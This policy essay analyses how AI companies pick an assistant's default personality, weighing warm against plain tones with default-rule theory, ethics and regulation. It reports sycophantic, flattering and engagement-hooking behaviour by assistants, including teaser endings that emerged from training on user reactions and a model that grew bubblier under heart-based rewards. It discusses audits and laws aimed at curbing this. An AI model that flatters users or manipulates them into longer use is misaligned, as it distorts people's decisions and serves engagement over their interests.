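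American sales law has both kinds of default. If a contract doesn't state the price, the court supplies a reasonable one, but if it doesn't state the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it. The buyer and seller can easily write down the quantity, whereas a court would struggle to guess it, so the law gives them a strong reason to do it themselves.

An assistant's maker could set a penalty default, one that users would want to change, to push them to state their preferences. The offset default in Carroll and colleagues' pension model works this way. But unlike people who sign contracts, passive users don't know that they are agreeing to something, so they would keep the unwanted default without saying what they prefer.

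Ayres and Gertner also considered cases where one side knows more than the other. An estate agent usually knows who gets the deposit when a buyer backs out, but the seller often doesn't. If the law gives the whole deposit to the seller unless the contract says otherwise, an agent who wants a share has to bring it up, so the seller learns that the deposit is negotiable.

With assistants, the company is the better-informed side, because it knows that users can change the assistant's manner and many users don't know they can. If people use a warm assistant more, a plain default would slightly penalise the company and give it a reason to tell users about the friendlier setting. Users who find warmth comforting would then be more likely to get it. With a warm default, the company has less reason to tell users who find warmth irritating about the plain setting, unless they are about to leave.

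The drawback is that the company might persuade users to choose the warm setting even if warmth misleads them, and it would have no reason to mention that risk. A penalty default makes the company disclose only what it profits from disclosing, so someone else would have to make it disclose the rest.

### Where the answers agree and where they conflict

All of these approaches favour making it easy to leave the default. If switching is quick, users who find warmth comforting have little reason to complain about a plain default, and neither do users who find warmth irritating if the default is warm. But an opt-out that hardly anyone uses can mainly benefit whoever provides it. A contributor to the Crooked Timber discussion claims that governments let people opt out of pension schemes, knowing that few will, because they need political cover. A settings menu could give an AI company similar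 cover.

They also mostly rule out deception. Users can't make an informed choice about an assistant that falsely claims to have had experiences like theirs, and such a claim would be hard to justify to someone who believed it. Adding up welfare is the least reliable protection, because a comforting lie that nobody discovered could in principle increase total welfare. In practice, a company that lies to millions of people should expect some of them to find out.

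The approaches agree most strongly on keeping accuracy separate from tone. If the company can make the warm assistant as even-handed as the plain one, the five misled users get the comfort without the bad decision, and nobody else loses anything. Their agreement on the default itself then breaks down:

| What the default should serve | Best default while warmth misleads five users | Best default once it misleads nobody |
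|---|---|---|
| The taste of most users | Plain | Plain |
| Each user's informed choice | Plain for 75, warm for 25 | Plain for 70, warm for 30 |
| Total welfare | Plain, by 20 | Warm, by 80 |
| The worst affected | Plain | Warm |
| What nobody could reasonably reject | Plain by outcomes, warm by prospects | Warm |

As long as the warm assistant misleads people, there is a good case for the plain default on nearly every view. If it stopped misleading them, majority taste would still favour plain, but total welfare, priority for the worst affected and Scanlon's test would all favour warm. This assumes that comfort matters five times as much to each person as irritation does. If it mattered only twice as much, total welfare would favour plain again, by 10, while Scanlon's test would still favour warm.

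Easy switching makes this conflict less serious. Suppose nobody is misled and each user who switches loses 0.5. If everyone is willing to switch, the plain default is better in total because only 30 people have to do so. But passive users keep whatever default they are given, and each comforted user loses 5 under the plain default, while each irritated user loses 1 under the warm one. If passive users are equally common in both groups, the warm default becomes better once they make up more than a fifth of all users.

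Some conflicts would remain even if everyone paid attention. Suppose the company can't fully separate warmth from bad advice, and it tells a user that the warm setting makes people slightly worse at judging their own quarrels. She understands, and chooses it anyway because she is lonely. She should have the warm setting if her informed judgement decides the matter, but if her welfare does, the company might be right to refuse. It would have to be confident that it understood her life better than she did. If she is quarrelling with her sister, her sister's interests count too, because her sister never agreed to the setting.

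## How companies explain their choice, and what could hold them to it

Companies rarely defend a default personality by saying whose preferences it serves. Most publish documents about how they want their models to behave, but the reasons they give tend to support having some default more than the particular one they chose.

### The published reasons

OpenAI has given the longest explanation. Its March 2026 post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, calls a default the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. Defaults let people know what to expect without writing their own instructions, and people can still ask for a different tone, depth or format.

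These are good reasons for having a default, but not for making it warm. A reliably curt assistant would be just as predictable and, if it became friendlier on request, just as easy to steer. The phrase "best guess" is more relevant to which default to choose, but it is ambiguous. It could mean the warmth a random user is most likely to want, which is 2 among the 100 hypothetical users because sixty of them want exactly that. It could also mean the warmth that would do the least damage if nobody switched, which is 4.2, even though none of them wants that level. OpenAI doesn't say which it means, and it has not published the evidence behind its guess about warmth.

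The October 2025 version of the Model Spec came closer to defending a particular manner. OpenAI wanted replies to be suitable for sharing with a colleague, a teacher or a doctor. That is a good reason for a fairly professional default, since an overfamiliar reply can embarrass someone who forwards it, while a slightly stiff one does little harm in private. In the same document, OpenAI defended warmth as a way to make the assistant more approachable and less mechanical, and hoped to leave users "energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling". This supports some warmth but no particular amount, and the feeling it describes is close to what a thumbs-up measures. OpenAI did say that the model should be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy.

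OpenAI's later decision to retire most of its style guidance is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave in March. It said then that people should be able to "point to text when behavior surprises them", and that a bare rule such as "be helpful and safe" would leave nothing specific to debate. Someone who finds a new model too gushing can now point only to a general aim that style should suit people's preferences, and OpenAI can reply that the model's style meets that aim. OpenAI also said in March that some detailed rules existed because earlier models couldn't work out the right behaviour for themselves. That may explain why the models no longer need the text, but critics still need it to challenge how the models behave.

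Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as teaching the chatbot how to think, not just what to do. The constitution is more specific about flattery and reliance than about warmth. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase how much they use it. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. It can also give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has support elsewhere. Users can change some defaults, for example by asking for harsh feedback.

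Anthropic's reasoning rules out some defaults, including a flattering one that people enjoy but would not endorse. It doesn't settle how warm the default should be, because trusted friends can be affectionate or brusque. Infante and colleagues' objection about informed preferences also applies, since someone whose taste depends on the default might endorse either manner on reflection.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft from September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that concentrates on keeping people in control of very capable AI and is meant to guide models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the code puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down. An assistant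 could follow these rules with either a warm or a plain personality.

Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app mostly concern harmful content. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its assistant, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to a prompt made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and in one from 2025 it told Claude not to open by praising the user's question. A published prompt lets outsiders see exactly what the company asked for and when that changed. But the company usually doesn't give its reasons, and the prompt doesn't show how post-training had already shaped the model's manner.

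### When warmth is good for business

If people return more often to a warm assistant, its maker has a reason to ship one whether or not the warmth is good for users. *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals* (Nolan, May 2025) reports that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, hoped to attract young people with an emotionally intelligent assistant that behaved more like an empathetic companion. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that Sam Altman generally agreed with the user quoted in its title.

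Neither statement shows that a company chose a manner against its users' interests, since people may prefer a friendlier assistant because it serves them better. The incentive also depends on how the company earns money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains when subscribers renew, but each extra message adds to its costs. If the company sells advertising, each message is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

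OpenAI has said publicly that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Its Model Spec also forbids the model itself to pursue revenue. In the Spec's example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should explain that the free plan may be enough instead of pushing the paid one.

A company's reason for making an assistant warm is hard to check, because a single friendly reply doesn't reveal whether the company wanted to bring people back. A model can also learn this kind of friendliness without being given a revenue goal. Meta's experimental assistant became bubblier because its training rewarded hearts from users, which the researchers had chosen partly as a sign that users would return.

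The word "non-beneficial" also lets OpenAI decide which use is beneficial. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night may be getting comfort or becoming dependent, and the usage logs look the same either way. Kirk and colleagues had to question the same people repeatedly for a month to identify those who wanted the assistant more while liking it less.

A commercial bias could be too small for anyone to notice. Suppose that, for each of the 100 users, the company values the gain from an extra point of warmth as much as avoiding 2 units of that user's loss. If nobody switches, the company would set the default at 5.2 instead of 4.2, and the total loss would rise from 976 to 1,076, or about 10 per cent. A company with no commercial motive could easily make the same mistake because its surveys were imperfect. Outsiders who saw only the default could not tell these companies apart, and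 the staff who chose it might not be sure of their own motives.

### The teaser endings

In early 2026, ChatGPT often ended its replies with a hook. On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", citing "You'll never believe…" as one example. TechRadar had already published custom instructions to suppress these endings, which it called clickbait designed to keep people in the conversation.

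OpenAI has not explained where the habit came from, and there is no public evidence that anyone designed it. Offering to continue is often useful, for example when someone asks about a visa and may not know there is a fee. Training on users' reactions could also reward replies that hold something back without anyone intending it, much as the reward for the Nerdy preset spread mentions of goblins. OpenAI may also have overcorrected. In its 3 March release notes, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant reduces "unnecessary dead ends", and a model trained to avoid dead ends might end too many replies with an invitation. But the phrase may refer to refusals, and the timing could be a coincidence.

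Whatever the cause, the endings conflicted with OpenAI's guidance. Under the 2025 Spec, the model was supposed to ask questions that helped it serve the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going". The fix counts in OpenAI's favour, though the company also had a commercial reason to stop irritating users. To learn more, outsiders would need to know whether conversations became shorter after the update and whether OpenAI had counted longer conversations as a success when it tested the model, but the company appears to have published neither.

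Teasers were fairly easy to correct because they annoyed people. But if an assistant keeps people talking by making them feel understood, they are more likely to thank its maker than to complain.

### Whether competition is enough

One could argue that none of this needs outside control, because users who dislike ChatGPT's manner can move to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the developers who build on its models. The 2025 Spec gives them wide latitude on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market".

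Companies respond to angry customers. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and later made its default warmer. TechRadar suggests another mistake over personality could lead users to leave. But it also reports that the "cancel GPT" campaign of early 2026 began after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, and that anger about GPT-4o added to it. A count of the people who left would therefore not show how many objected to the tone.

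The search engine experiment suggests that many people wouldn't leave even if the product became noticeably worse. With assistants, a good settings menu could weaken competition further, because attentive users who dislike the default can change it instead of leaving. Passive users neither change it nor leave, so the company might lose very few customers over a badly chosen default unless it caused a public row.

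Competition may even push companies towards too much warmth. People often choose a product on early impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that these favour warmth more than a month's use does. A company could therefore lose users on the first day with the default that would have suited them best after a month. Competition also doesn't help the people a user quarrels with, because they aren't the ones choosing the assistant.

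Competition should work better for accuracy. Reviewers can publish error rates, and nearly all customers want fewer errors, so a company is more likely to lose customers to a rival if its warm assistant gives bad medical advice than if it is a little too friendly.

### Asking the public

A company could give its default more authority by letting the public help choose it. OpenAI tried something like this in 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. Its account of the survey, *Collective alignment* (2025), acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone.

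About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four replies by personal preference and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the replies to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed half the time. The model's rankings closely matched participants' on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

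OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. In the other, a reasoning model drafted the proposals and tested whether they brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher couldn't read every response to a much larger survey.

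OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They had reason not to follow the rankings automatically, because participants had judged each prompt separately, without considering risks such as mass political persuasion.

The survey seems to have had little to do with personality. OpenAI published the revised Spec on 12 September 2025, and its release notes mention public input for the sections on safety limits and seeking the truth. The same update expanded the guidance on the default personality, but the notes don't attribute that to the survey. This is a missed opportunity, because OpenAI says public input is more likely to change lower-ranked rules, and most of its rules on tone ranked lowest.

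The sample was also too small to say much about individual countries. Countries outside the United States had about 37 participants each on average, so even with random sampling a national percentage could be wrong by 16 points in either direction. OpenAI acknowledges that it never took the final proposals back to participants, and that a largely automated process may not give its rules enough legitimacy. It published the data, so outsiders can check its analysis.

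A better way to choose a personality would be to have a representative panel use two or three for several weeks, then tell its members what researchers know about errors and attachment. The members would then say which personality new users should get, rather than which one they would pick for themselves. The company could promise beforehand to either adopt the panel's choice or publish its reasons for refusing. Without such a promise, it could ignore any choice it disagreed with.

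### Disclosure, notice and outside tests

OpenAI's release notes already record many changes to ChatGPT's manner but give few reasons for them. The notes on the two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in early 2026 described the improvements but didn't include test results or mention who might dislike the changes.

A note about a different setting was more informative. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI explained that on 10 January it had reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at the standard setting, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It had also reduced the time at the extended setting by mistake, and had now restored it. The note appeared 25 days after the change, but notes on personality could likewise give a date, a reason and an admission of any error.

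Companies could also publish the share of users who change the default. That figure would be easy to misread on its own, because people who keep the default out of inertia would appear satisfied with it. Companies could therefore also report how many users had ever opened the personality menu, how many kept what they chose, and how often people had to repeat a request for a different tone. The most useful figure would come from the randomised trial of defaults suggested earlier, if the company reported how satisfied each group was months later. All these figures would reveal much less to rivals than details of how companies train their models, though companies may still object to publishing them on competitive grounds.

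OpenAI already commonly gives advance notice when it retires a model, though in May 2026 it gave users of GPT-4.5 only 30 days, compared with 90 for users of o3. It usually announces changes to the default model's personality on the day they take effect. Requiring notice for every change would be a mistake, because it would have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o in use for longer. A company could promise notice for changes of taste, such as more jokes, and keep the right to fix harmful traits immediately, as long as it said which kind of change it was making.

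Someone also has to check whether the assistant behaves as the company describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Spec, which covers personality and style among other subjects. The tests use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that its models have improved, though it notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. These tests are useful, but OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the models and assessed the results. The tests also can't detect when a model departs from style guidance that the Spec no longer contains.

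Outsiders can do some of this work. Kirk and colleagues have scored 100 models on relationship-seeking behavior toward users. An independent auditor could hold the same set of conversations with each assistant after every update and publish how often it praised the user, changed its verdict under pressure or ended with a line meant to keep the user talking. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the first reply alone reveals little sycophancy, so the conversations would need several turns.

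Such an audit would miss changes that depend on a user's history, and it couldn't show what the company was trying to achieve. To learn that, the auditor would need to see which signals the company rewarded in training and which results led it to release the model. An audit of style should also check for other changes in the model's behavior. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies, because its monitoring had detected more content that might break its rules.

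In December 2025, dozens of American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for audits by independent auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval. The letter wasn't binding, but attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws.

### What the law covers

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to limit how warm a general-purpose assistant may be by default. The closest rules deal with companion chatbots, children and manipulation.

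| Measure | Status | What it says that bears on manner |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Requires regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires reminders to minors, at least every three hours, to take a break |
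| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have kept children from companions liable to put validation above accuracy or safety |
| US Senate's GUARD Act | Introduced in October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | Introduced in 2026 | Targets excessive praise meant to make minors attached or prolong their use |

The New York and California laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They don't otherwise regulate the assistant's tone, so a companion chatbot can flatter someone for three hours, remind them that it is software, and then continue flattering them. An early draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

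SB 243 could still influence a general assistant's default personality. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A warm assistant with a good memory fits the law's description of a covered system better than a plain one, so a company that wanted to avoid being covered would have a reason to choose a less warm default. However, a court might look at what the product can do instead of how it behaves by default.

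AB 1064 came closest to making sycophancy itself a legal problem, though only for children. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these products. The Washington bill is meant to avoid that difficulty by naming particular techniques. "Excessive" praise will still be hard to define, since a child who has just solved a difficult problem may deserve a lot of praise.

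The EU's ban covers adults and general assistants, but its threshold is high. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people less willing to apologise. A regulator might accept that as a distortion of their decisions, but would find it harder to show that one missing apology was a significant harm. The Digital Services Act's separate rules against deceptive design apply to online platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously count. The European Commission has been preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with addictive design.

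Regulators may be able to get the information that outside auditors lack. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion-like chatbots and how they test for harm.

The Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which could give a published commitment legal force. A regulator would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise about "non-beneficial" time, because OpenAI decides what counts as beneficial. It could much more easily enforce a promise never to count longer conversations as a success when testing a default personality.
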